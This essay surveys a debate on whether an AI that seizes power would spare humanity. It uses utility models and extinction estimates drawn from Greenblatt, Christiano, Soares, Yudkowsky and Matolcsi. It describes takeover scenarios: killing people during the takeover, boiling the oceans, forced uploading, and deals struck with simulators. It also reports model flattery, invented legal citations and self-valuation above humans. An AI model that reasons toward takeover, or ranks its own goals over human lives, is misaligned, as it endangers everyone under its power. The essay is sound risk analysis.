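Humans could earn a good living as long as AIs were short of something important. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that computing power is scarce, so machines will have to specialise and leave people the work that depends on judgment or physical presence. Suppose an AI-run robot lays cable ten times as fast as a person, but the AI could earn $1,000 an hour by using the robot's chips for research instead. The AI would then pay a person up to $100 an hour to lay the cable.

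Those wages would last only while chips were scarce. If the AI could build more chips and robots until running one more cost only $1 an hour, it would pay a person no more than 10 cents an hour. It might not want human help even for free. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* asks how little a toddler would have to charge before you let them cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. You would have to supervise the toddler, and you might lose the ingredients.

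Another reply is that taking things by force also uses resources. One of Yudkowsky's readers points out that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has no reason to, because it would gain less than it would spend on the war. An AI might leave humans alone for the same reason, especially if attacking them made other AIs distrust it. This reply works if humans can make an attack more trouble than their land and sunlight are worth. Yudkowsky's defenders doubt that humans could, because they expect a superintelligence to develop weapons that would kill everyone before anyone could fight back.

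AIs might also pay extra for things because humans made them, as some shoppers do for Amish crafts. That trade would depend on the AIs liking something about humans. Similarly, the number of horses in the United States has recovered to more than 6 million partly because people enjoy riding. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans can't stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could always find a better use for their matter and energy. If they are right, human survival would depend on the AI caring about humans.

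## Which kinds of slight concern would keep humans alive

An AI could care about humans and still give them nothing. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover argued that an AI that cared a millionth as much about humans as about its other projects wouldn't necessarily spend a millionth of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If the two sell for the same price, they buy only peaches, unless they want variety.

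### Weight and price

Suppose an AI gets *a* units of value from each unit of resources it spends on its own projects, and *b* from each unit it spends on humans. If it gives humans a share *h* of everything, its total value is

a(1 − h) + bh

Whenever *b* is smaller than *a*, the AI does best by setting *h* to zero, because moving resources from humans to its projects always raises the total. Even an AI that valued spending on humans 99% as much as spending on its projects would give humans nothing. Its concern for humans is proportional, meaning that twice the spending is always worth twice as much to it.

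Satiable concern is different, because a fixed outcome, such as existing humans staying alive, is all it asks for. Let *w* be the weight the AI puts on that outcome, and let *r* be the share of the reachable resources left for its own projects. Its total value is

(1 − w)r + wS

where *S* is 1 if humans live and 0 if they die. Keeping them alive takes a share *c*, the price of sparing. The AI gets (1 − w)(1 − c) + w if it spares humans and 1 − w if it lets them die, so it spares them when

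w > (1 − w)c

For a tiny weight, 1 − w is almost exactly 1, and the AI spares humans whenever the weight is greater than the price.

If an AI gives human survival a weight of one in a million, and sparing humans means giving up a billionth of the value it could otherwise get, it gains a thousand times more than it loses by sparing them. It would keep sparing them until the loss rose to about a millionth, which is what it would lose by delaying its expansion for several thousand years. But it would give humans nothing beyond survival.

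The idea that a weak concern earns a small allotment is exactly right in one special case, when the AI values spending on each purpose logarithmically. Each doubling of spending on a given purpose is then worth the same to the AI, however much it already spends, and the AI does best by giving each purpose a share of its spending equal to that purpose's weight.

| How the AI values spending on humans | Share it gives them at a weight of one in a million |
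|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | Nothing |
| Logarithmically, like its other spending | One part in a million |
| Only up to the point where they survive | One part in a billion |

Greenblatt replied to the reader that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of your resources, even after learning that you are extremely rich. He would call the taste for apples a slight preference, and he agrees that this might not save anyone.

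A weight of one in a million is also larger than it sounds, because with some 20 billion galaxies in reach, the AI would value human survival as much as 20,000 galaxies. An AI that valued it only as much as one galaxy would accept a month's delay to spare humans, since that loses about a quarter of a galaxy, but it would refuse a year's delay, which loses about three. If ten times as many galaxies were in reach, that AI would refuse even a month's delay, because it would lose more than two. Greenblatt grants that a billionth of everything would be a huge amount to an AI. He adds that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

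This explains an apparent conflict with Mohseni, who finds that an AI with an insatiable goal must put a weight close to 1 on human welfare if humans are to do well. In Mohseni's model, the value of the AI's own projects grows with its capability, while the value of human welfare has a ceiling. The model above can include this if the whole reachable universe is worth *K* to the AI, instead of 1, before weighting. The AI then spares humans when

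w > Kc / (1 + Kc)

If sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the weight must exceed a billionth when *K* is 1, a half when *K* is a billion, and 99.9% when *K* is a trillion. Mohseni's condition has the same form but requires more than survival, since humans must end up at least as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni warns that a number for the weight is meaningless until we choose the units. The hopeful argument therefore needs an AI that cares about its share of the universe, or whose other goals have a limit. It doesn't work for an AI that values each extra galaxy as much as the last while its regard for humans stays fixed.

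Greenblatt's critic also worried about AIs that choose partly at random. Such an AI might say it would preserve Earth if asked for a quick answer, but preserving Earth takes a long series of decisions. If the AI had to favour humans ten times in a row, with a 40% chance each time, its chance of doing so would be about one in 9,500.

### What Christiano means by kindness

The model treats "humans survive" as a simple fact that an AI might care about. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano described one kind of concern that could lead to this, which he called "kindness". He meant caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, even when they cannot reward or punish anyone. He measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping them get what they want.

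In Christiano's example, someone who only liked how cows look might satisfy that preference better by replacing them with "highly optimized cow-shaped objects". He argued that people also care a little about what actual cows want, and try not to help them in ways the cows would find crazy if they understood. An AI with proportional concern for humans might have no kindness in this sense, since it would never set aside a share for them.

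Soares preferred to call this pseudokindness because he thought "kindness" carried too many other associations. He accepted that current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he disputed what the right way is, and whether an AI with some regard for weak agents would be likely to choose it.

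### Getting what you wish for

An AI could try to satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, but Soares expects that only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves this way. He also asks what a pseudokind AI would do with a baby. If the AI grants what the baby wants now, the baby may never grow up.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky give more examples. The AI might let anyone wish for anything, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite as well as their love, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might put everyone into a simulation and leave them alone there, and the first people to master the controls would become permanent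 dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples to show how many things "caring a little about humans" could mean, not as predictions.

Christiano replied to Soares that ordinary helpers avoid most of this by asking. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the proposed help, they try something else. He thought that respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their independence, and he saw no need for a complete theory of what people would want after ideal reflection. He argued that if humans met a weaker species that could talk to them clearly, most people would find out that its members didn't want to be murdered and would not murder them.

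Soares answered that people might not object in time. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they could approve of every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time. He thought an AI could avoid this only by working out what people would want if they were wiser, and he was much more sceptical that an AI would care about that.

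Christiano has the stronger argument about survival, though his reply does less to show that people would have good lives. Most of the bad readings of what humans want would leave people alive, but confined or under rules they would come to hate. Another participant pointed out that not wanting to die is such a simple and deep preference that almost any reading should include it. By the end of the conversation, Soares was somewhat closer to thinking that an unfriendly AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them.

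An AI might also follow a measure of human welfare that is only loosely connected to how people are doing. Mohseni analyzes a measure that responds only partly to human welfare and otherwise stays constant. If an AI puts a weight of one in a million on such a measure, and only a thousandth of the measure tracks human survival, the AI behaves as if its weight were about one in a billion. If keeping humans alive took a billionth of the AI's resources, that weight would leave almost no margin. The calculation doesn't cover measures that improve when people are harmed, which would be worse.

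### Humans with improvements

An AI may want humans around without wanting to keep the existing ones. Soares doubts that even people are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could raise them to a higher state in which they learned the meaning of friendship. An AI can easily avoid spending even a trillionth of its resources on existing humans if those resources could go to something it likes slightly better. This is why *But why would the AI kill us?* says that, to spare people, an AI must enjoy having them around more than any puppets it could build from their parts.

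Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, expected something similar. He thought an AI with some regard for human-like beings would probably care about an exaggerated ideal of them that suited its own tastes. For an AI trained on text, that ideal might be a mind much better than any human at producing internet text, though he called this example very speculative.

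Replacements also let the AI expand without delay, because it can build imitation humans at any time. Delay accounts for most of what the AI gives up by sparing real people, so an AI that valued imitations and real people equally would choose imitations. An AI that gave humanity a weight of one in a million, and had to give up a billionth of what it could otherwise gain to spare real people, would spare them only if it thought that replacing them lost at least a thousandth of what it valued in humanity.

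Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that human moral theories can also lead to killing people. A strict utilitarian with enough power would break them down for material, because the most efficient machinery for producing pleasure would produce much more of it than human bodies do. Carlsmith calls someone "nice" if they give other agents' preferences some weight of their own. A nice agent has a reason not to kill aliens who don't want to die, even if the aliens have different values and nobody could punish the killer.

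Many people would like to improve animals, perhaps by making them tamer or less cruel to one another, but very few would rebuild their friends to suit their own tastes. One participant in a later discussion drew this contrast and expected AIs to see humans the way people see animals or cultures. That is plausible for an AI whose concern comes from reading about humanity in general. The kindness Christiano describes would rule out replacing humans, because it is concern for individuals who already exist and can refuse.

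### Whether the concern survives reflection

Habryka also doubted that pseudokindness would last as an AI grew wiser. He thought "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" were probably confused concepts, which a powerful mind would replace with better ones. He expected his own views to change too, and after enough thought he might see no reason to favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could have lived instead.

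He compared this to belief in gods. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that modern people give nothing to the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people give nothing because they have stopped thinking of the world in those terms, not because they have become cruel to these beings. Humans are in a stronger position than the gods, since they clearly exist and can speak for themselves, but an AI might still decide that "what humans want" has no definite meaning.

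Christiano thought Habryka was really claiming that people, given time to reflect, would destroy existing creatures to make room for better ones. He didn't believe that people would give up 99% of their kindness this way. Even if they did, the remaining kindness could still be enough to keep humans alive. A weight of one in a million would fall to one in a hundred million, which is still ten times the one-in-a-billion share of resources needed to spare them. But Habryka worried that the concern would shift to something else, in which case the weight on existing people could fall to zero.

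Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, choose to end human lives against people's wishes. He could imagine choosing to end surplus copies of himself to free resources for something better, but partly because he would consent to it. He also expected many agents to make deals or commitments before they finished reflecting. An AI that promised early to protect humans might keep the promise even after it stopped caring about them.

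### Leaving people alone

Most of these troubles begin when the AI tries to give people something. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, proposed strict nonintervention as a first approximation to pseudokindness. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed computation, give it some computing power, and let it run indefinitely. Nesov thought that describing pseudokindness in terms of satisfying preferences encourages an AI to look for ways to influence people and to make every possible improvement. Taken literally, his proposal would require the AI to turn everyone into software, which is itself an enormous intervention. But the AI could apply the same idea to a living planet by keeping its machines away.

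David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, had a similar aim for AI safety. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his suggestion that AI should "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered much less ambitious than giving it human values. Defending people takes more than leaving them alone, because an AI that only restrained itself wouldn't stop another AI from dismantling Earth.

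Carlsmith explains how restraint differs from pursuing a goal by imagining law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their own garages and gardens with them. A utilitarian might regret the waste of space, but a liberal would let them continue because the garages are theirs. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do with their own things a "meddling preference". An AI that avoided meddling could leave Earth to humans even if it thought they were using it badly. It could also take almost everything else, since, as Carlsmith remarks, distant galaxies aren't ours in any meaningful sense.

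Restraint therefore requires very little, but an AI would have to decide what counts as human territory. If it respected only people's bodies and houses, it could block the Sun and let everyone freeze without touching anyone. People have driven many animals to extinction this way, by using land and water for their own purposes. The boundary would have to include sunlight, air and a tolerable temperature. Carlsmith admits that even ordinary boundaries have no settled account. For example, it is unclear whether wild animals own their territory, and most people think outsiders may enter a home to stop someone from torturing a child.

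We can give restraint a weight in an AI's values, as before, so that the AI leaves people alone unless it would gain more than a millionth of the universe by interfering. We can also rank restraint above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses such a ranking, called a lexicographic utility, to describe an AI that is useful but also lets people shut it down. The AI compares its options by the first item on a list and uses the second only to break ties. If leaving people alone came first, the AI would spare them however much it could gain by interfering.

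An AI like that has much more than slight concern for humans, and it might be hard to live with. Almost anything it did would carry some minute risk of harming someone, so it might give up all its other projects to make that risk slightly smaller. If leaving people alone were instead its last priority, the AI would spare humans only when it was otherwise indifferent, and it would let them die to avoid even a one-in-a-billion loss to its other goals.

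### Four hard cases

*Varieties of doom* observes that people react to many different AI outcomes with the fear of death, though some are less bad than death and some are worse. Four of these outcomes show what different kinds of AI concern for humans would allow.

| What the AI wants | A human zoo | Forced uploading | Shelters on a ruined Earth | People remade to be happier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
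| The human species to continue | Yes | If uploads count as human | Yes | If they still count as human |
| As much human happiness as possible | Only until it can make happier humans | Yes | Only until it can make happier humans | Yes |
| Existing people to get what they want | If they agree | No | If they agree | If they agree |
| To leave existing people alone | No | No | No | No |

An AI that cared only about preserving the species might keep a breeding population, as in a zoo, and let everyone else die. If it kept 8,000 of eight billion people, 99.9999% would die. Humans often protect an endangered species in a similar way, while doing very little for its individual members. Keeping everyone alive would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, so a little concern for individuals would be enough for it to do so.

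Forcibly uploading people, so that they are stored as software, is the most tempting shortcut because it would probably take the fewest resources. Christiano thought this possibility was important for an AI with only one part in a trillion of kindness, but at one part in a billion he didn't think people would have to die at all. Greenblatt finds it natural for an AI to avoid uploading people who would regard it as death, since keeping them physically alive takes few extra resources.

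A reader replied that the AI might arrange things so that people chose to be uploaded. It could offer them death, a bare existence in a shelter, or life as software with a thousand times the standard of living. Most people might choose the third, but their consent would be doubtful because the AI had chosen the alternatives. Making this offer would be consistent with following people's stated wishes, but not with a commitment to leaving them alone.

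An AI that cared only about human survival could keep everyone alive in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans, and it would have no reason to preserve Earth. Preserving Earth would mean doing more of its building in space, which Greenblatt guesses would delay its expansion by less than three years and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose it only about half a billionth of the reachable galaxies. An AI that gave human survival a weight of one in a million would accept that loss to preserve Earth if it cared about people's homes and surroundings at least a two-thousandth as much as their lives.

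Strict restraint can fail in the opposite way. If another AI or an accident had already started to ruin Earth, an AI that refused to interfere would let people die even if it could have built shelters for them. An AI might sometimes have to move people to save them, and one with the kindness Christiano describes would ask them first.

**People remade to be happier.** Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that wanted to preserve humans to also want to change them in some ways. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that even conservationists might edit nature to remove mosquitoes that kill children or larvae that eat their hosts alive. An AI that edited everyone to be cheerful might consider humanity saved. Redwood Research's definition of death includes changing someone without informed consent into an extremely different person, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve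 of the AI, so it would count many of these people as dead.

In the harder version, the AI changes people gradually. It offers them a small improvement in mood, they accept and are pleased, and it offers another. After a thousand such steps, people have agreed to every change but are no longer much like they were at the start. Soares warned that asking at every step doesn't prevent this. Restraint would prevent it, because the AI would never make the first offer. But people left to themselves could do the same thing to one another, or destroy themselves in some other way, and Nesov acknowledged that a closed world has this weakness. He pointed out that humanity is already running that risk by building dangerous AI, without any outside interference.

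## How likely one dominant AI is to have slight concern and act on it

People who agree that sparing humanity would take very little still disagree about whether an AI would want to do it. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive after a takeover. A reader who shared many of his intuitions would go no higher than 10 to 15%. Nobody has seen an AI in that position, so both sides extrapolate from people, the only very powerful minds we know, and from today's language models.

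### What human kindness suggests

Christiano thinks humanity devotes much more than a millionth of its resources to what weak creatures want, even creatures that can't reward or punish anyone. A millionth of the world's income is about $100 million a year, and a single large animal charity can spend more. An AI a thousand times less kind would still give up a billionth of its resources, which is about what Greenblatt thinks it would take to preserve Earth. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. He found it striking to be so confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, the one example we have.

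He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy and have many parts, as human preferences do, and each part could include some kindness. If an AI had 1,000 independent motives, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind to humans, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them was. But if all the motives came from the same training and leaned the same way, having 1,000 of them might make kindness little more likely than having one.

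Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship. Their neighbours were usually their allies, so they benefited from being nice to whoever was around. They understood other people partly through empathy, and later they had religion and a belief in objective morality. As Christiano summarises this view, evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind, and an AI made by machine learning would have almost none.

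Christiano thinks such a long list weakens the argument. If a single accident had made people kind, humans might be a rare exception, but if ten accidents each contributed a little, another species would probably have a few of its own. If the ten contributions were equal and independent, kindness would vary between species about a third as much, relative to the average, as it would with one. This is a better reason to expect kindness in aliens than in AIs, because an AI might have had none of the ten.

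One opposing argument did seem compelling to Christiano. Evolution shaped people while they were still fairly dumb, and if it had kept optimizing them as they grew smarter, they might eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers do keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness made the AI do worse in training.

People are also a discouraging example. They kill tens of billions of farm animals a year and spend far more on meat, milk and eggs than on animal welfare. One participant in a 2024 discussion concluded that showing an AI would have a little kindness proves nothing unless we also show that its other goals won't outweigh it. Another thought Christiano overrated human kindness, which often drops to zero for animals or people outside someone's own group.

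Christiano had granted that people kill cows when it helps them get something they want, and claimed only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. People gain a lot from eating cattle, whereas a dominant AI might gain only a billionth by killing everyone. Soares finds the example less reassuring. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says people keep cows partly because nobody can yet rearrange the same matter into something more useful, and he thinks herds might collapse once factories can grow meat. But that could happen because farmers stop breeding cattle, and the last cows might live longer than cows do now.

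### What training might add

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and companies then train them to be helpful and harmless. A reader of the exchange expected the first stage to give a model about the range of kindness that people show in books and on the internet, and the second stage to make it kinder. Christiano pointed out that a model does well in training by being kind to humans, that it imitates people who are kind, and that the people it deals with expect it to seem kind. He thought these facts could leave the chance of real kindness at 50% or somewhat lower, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

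He thinks training is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. If someone had bred humans to be friendly and obedient, he thinks they would quite likely be friendly at every level of ability humans now have. If the smartest of those friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he expects it would stop working only far beyond current human ability. But an AI able to take over the world might well be that capable, and companies may not be that careful.

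Soares doubts that good behaviour in training is strong evidence of what an AI cares about. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, he imagines someone watching early humans, who ate healthily and had plenty of children. The observer could think that people cared about having descendants, or that they cared about things such as sweet food and sex, which happened to lead to healthy diets and children at the time. Both theories fit the evidence until people invent junk food and birth control. Similarly, a helpful chatbot might care about its users, or it might have other drives that happen to make it helpful for now.

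Soares tries to tell the two apart by looking for cases in which they predict different behaviour. Models have kept inventing court cases for legal briefs even when users told them to admit what they didn't know. They have also flattered people who were losing touch with reality, although the same models, when asked what to do for such a person, recommend telling them to get some sleep. He infers that the models have drives their makers didn't want. These cases are good evidence that training doesn't produce the drives developers intend, but weaker evidence that it leaves models with no concern for humans, because a model could have these faults and still care about people a billionth as much as about everything else.

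Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI that is nice 95% of the time as 95% nice. Their supplement to If Anyone Builds It distinguishes an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. An AI with all of them might give humans a small but good future, while one that lacked some might do something dreadful with whatever it set aside for humans. For example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. Those people would still be alive, so the distinction weakens the hope for a good future more than the hope for survival.

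*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) estimated how much language models value different outcomes by having them choose between many pairs. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they had a single set of values. Some of those values were ones no developer would have chosen on purpose. Models valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, and in some cases they valued themselves above humans.

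These results suggest that human lives already count for something in models' choices, but we can't easily generalize from them to an AI that has taken over. A chatbot gives up nothing when it says it would save a life, while a dominant AI might have to give up resources to spare humans. A chatbot's answers are also too noisy for us to detect a weight on human lives as small as one in a billion. Even a perfect measurement would describe only the current model, whose values could change as it became far more capable and reflected on them.

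An AI that takes over against its developers' wishes is also atypical. If 90% of very capable AIs had slight concern but the rest were ten times as likely to take over, only about 47% of the AIs that took over would have slight concern. Greenblatt's sceptical reader argues that to make an AI care about humans for their own sake, and keep caring as it became superintelligent, developers would have to get so much right that they would probably have prevented the takeover too. If the AI did end up with some human-related goal, the reader expects that 99% of the time it would satisfy that goal with crude simulated people who praised its work all day.

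Christiano would reply that humans are kind even though evolution wasn't trying to make them so. If slight concern can arise by accident, an AI could have it even if developers fail to instill it. Its likelihood then depends on how often such accidents happen, and humans are a single example, which is very little evidence about that. I therefore doubt any estimate close to zero or one.

### Sparing humans for a reward

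An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare them if it expected someone else to give it resources in return. Greenblatt includes such deals in his 85%. The other party might be an alien civilisation that the AI expected to meet as it spread. Greenblatt thinks kind aliens could offer enough even if they were a tiny fraction of all aliens, as long as they devoted a reasonable share of their resources to such deals.

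Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens. Greenblatt's sceptical reader thinks that, besides being kind, the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

The payment could also come from someone the AI never meets. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines a human civilisation that makes a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe. The civilisation then runs many simulations of worlds like ours, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If the AI takes over and commits to leaving humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets. If the AI harms humans, or tries to find out whether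 it is in a simulation before making the commitment, it gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI in the real world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it thinks the chance is *p*, sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one planet with probability 1 − *p*. It does better by sparing Earth when

10p > 1 − p

which means when *p* is greater than one in eleven, or about 9%.

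Matolcsi recognises that the AI's main loss might come from delay, and that ten planets wouldn't make up for losing three galaxies a year. He would therefore offer more. He estimates that a year's delay loses the AI at most a hundred-millionth of its reachable resources, even if aliens are expanding towards it, and he thinks enough people would give more than that to save their friends and families.

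This plan avoids some of the problems with relying on an AI's own concern for humans, because the AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward. Matolcsi tells the AI that he would give it the full ten planets for leaving people alone, with a deduction for each person it killed while taking over. He would give two planets for keeping only a small free population, or only uploads.

Soares had already criticised similar hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He says people often wrongly assume that agents who reason well about cooperation will be friendly to each other. One of his examples is the idea that an AI that only wanted paperclips might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

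His main objection to Matolcsi's plan is that there may be almost no survivors to offer an AI anything in exchange for sparing us. He uses the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. If humanity fails in our branch, it probably fails for the same reasons in nearly all the branches close to ours. Suppose it would have survived only if 75 coin flips had all come out differently. The survivors' branches would then have 1/2⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, so even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they could barely secure one star for us.

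Branches that split from ours decades ago would have different people and perhaps better odds of survival, but their survivors would have many more lost worlds to rescue. They would also be bidding against others, such as AIs bidding to have more planets turned into paperclips. Soares thought the survivors might prefer to spend the resources on themselves.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that these odds don't fit with Soares's own career. They argued that small accidents decided whether he was born, so if his work lowers the risk of a takeover by even one part in ten billion, a few chance events can change the outcome far more often than once in 2⁷⁵ tries. Soares answered that the outcome may be almost fixed even though nobody knows what it is, and that he works for the sake of the worlds where his choices matter. He also granted that 75 coin flips could very likely save humanity if they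 came 50 years earlier.

Other readers doubted that the survivors would keep the bargain. People who had been safe for a million years might see no reason to honour a promise their frightened ancestors made. An AI that won could also run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore humans.

Matolcsi then offered Soares a bet, and Soares changed his mind on two points while they were working out the terms. He decided he had been wrong to argue that distant civilisations couldn't aim their payments precisely enough at AIs that really existed. He also accepted that the share of aliens who would buy humans under a kind of mutual insurance contract was "not vanishingly small". He still thinks the scheme amounts to selling humans to nearby aliens and expects the result to be weird rather than nice.

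I give these deals some weight, but less than I give real concern for humans. They require the AI to act on an argument about beings it has never seen, and Matolcsi himself lists the possibility that it won't take the argument seriously. They also do little for people who get in its way during the takeover.

### What could stop a slightly concerned AI

An AI willing to give up at most a millionth of everything to keep humans alive would kill everyone if this raised its chance of taking over by more than about a millionth. Almost any military advantage would raise it by more than that. Matolcsi similarly says of his own plan that the AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if that brought it closer to ruling the world.

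Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people while taking over, because it would find it harder to make sure of winning any other way. It might keep killing afterwards if humans still posed a small threat, and failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs might also kill many. But the AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to avoid slaughter. He thinks the deaths could range from almost nobody to most people. A commenter on Soares's essay imagined a takeover by an AI with very slight concern for humans, in which hundreds of millions die in the fighting and the AI then rounds up most of the survivors and lets them choose between being frozen and being killed.

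An AI that took over without killing many people might still be too impatient to spare the rest. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would much rather lose a millionth of its resources than wait a month. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since much of what they stood to gain would have lost its value by the time they won, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

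That is true of very impatient AIs, but even a little impatience could make an AI with slight concern for humans refuse a short delay to spare them. If an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a ten-year takeover loses it only about a tenth of the prize, so it would still have good reason to try. But a month's delay would lose it about 0.08%, which is 800 times as much as an AI with a weight of one in a million would accept. Even an AI that discounted the future by 0.002% a year would refuse the delay. Patience therefore seems to me a bigger assumption than Greenblatt's discussion suggests.

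The AI might also want Earth itself. Christiano's example is an AI that wants to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre, so distant galaxies are no substitute. People living as densely as they do in Bangladesh would take up a little over 1% of Earth's surface, more than 10,000 times the share that a weight of one in a million would justify. The AI could move them into space, but only if it was willing to build habitats there first. An AI that wanted Earth only as its first factory could spare people more easily. Matolcsi suggests it could build on Mars instead, particularly if it needed time to think before launching its probes.

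Some AIs might want to harm people. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, which could leave it with strong but not necessarily good preferences about them. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that came to want whatever its training text mentioned would care about as much for Hell as for Heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people speak well of. Killing everyone would also take very few resources, so a slight dislike of people could be enough to make an AI do it, just as a slight concern could be enough to make it spare them.

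Greenblatt considers this unlikely. He thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people alive today. If he is right, though, the same reflection could weaken an AI's concern for those people. He also mentions that someone might pay an AI to threaten humans, or to carry out such a threat, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

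Finally, the AI might want to spare humans but never get round to it, because arranging such a small task seemed more trouble than it was worth. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely, because an AI might find it easy to add the task to a massive industrial programme. Unlike most minor projects, which an AI could put off for a thousand years, shelters for humans would have to be built before the oceans boiled.

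### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to spare humans at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive isn't enough at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70%.

He then gives about a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, of more than one part in a thousand. A motive that strong would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which brings the result to about 72%. The possibility that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly raises it to around 75%, leaving a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%, the same as the chance that the AI has no motive to spare humans.

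He adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction die |
| A wish to kill or harm humans | 4% | A further 4% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not killed everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including the cases where everyone does |

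If we treat the three causes as independent, the chance that humanity avoids extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That makes extinction about 22% likely, and Greenblatt's estimate is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll. On average, about half of everyone alive would die.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The result depends heavily on the 85%. If we replace it with his reader's 10 to 15% and keep the other steps the same, expansion alone would cause extinction in 85 to 90% of takeovers. The reader gives only about 1% to a concern that comes from training and another 1% to deals with humans in other branches. Nearly all the rest, 5 to 10%, comes from trade with aliens.

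The reader also gives an example of an AI that cares about humans, but too little to spare them. This AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000, so killing eight billion people is as bad for it as losing eight million stars. That is far more than one solar system, but the AI has at least 10²¹ stars in reach and would lose eight million of them by waiting less than half an hour, so it would kill everyone to avoid a month's delay.

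### Other estimates

Christiano's overall figure is close to Greenblatt's, but Christiano gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions of people, whereas Greenblatt expects half of all people to die on average. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he could see putting the chance that an AI cares a little about humans as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. He also thinks mass death is more likely to come from killing during the takeover than from an AI's complete indifference.

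Another commenter in that thread gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest, which makes extinction about 33% likely. The commenter later added a note that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely.

Soares is much more pessimistic. In 2023 he hadn't tried to work out how confident he was that people would end up dead, and wasn't sure whether he would go above 90%. In 2025 he told Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would be a death sentence.

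In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that a partial catastrophe is unlikely and that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. He thinks people would fight an AI whose factories were boiling the oceans, and either they would stop it early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also expects societies under attack to hold up for a while and then collapse suddenly, as when an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals and death rates soar. Fatal airliner crashes follow a similar pattern. About half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers.

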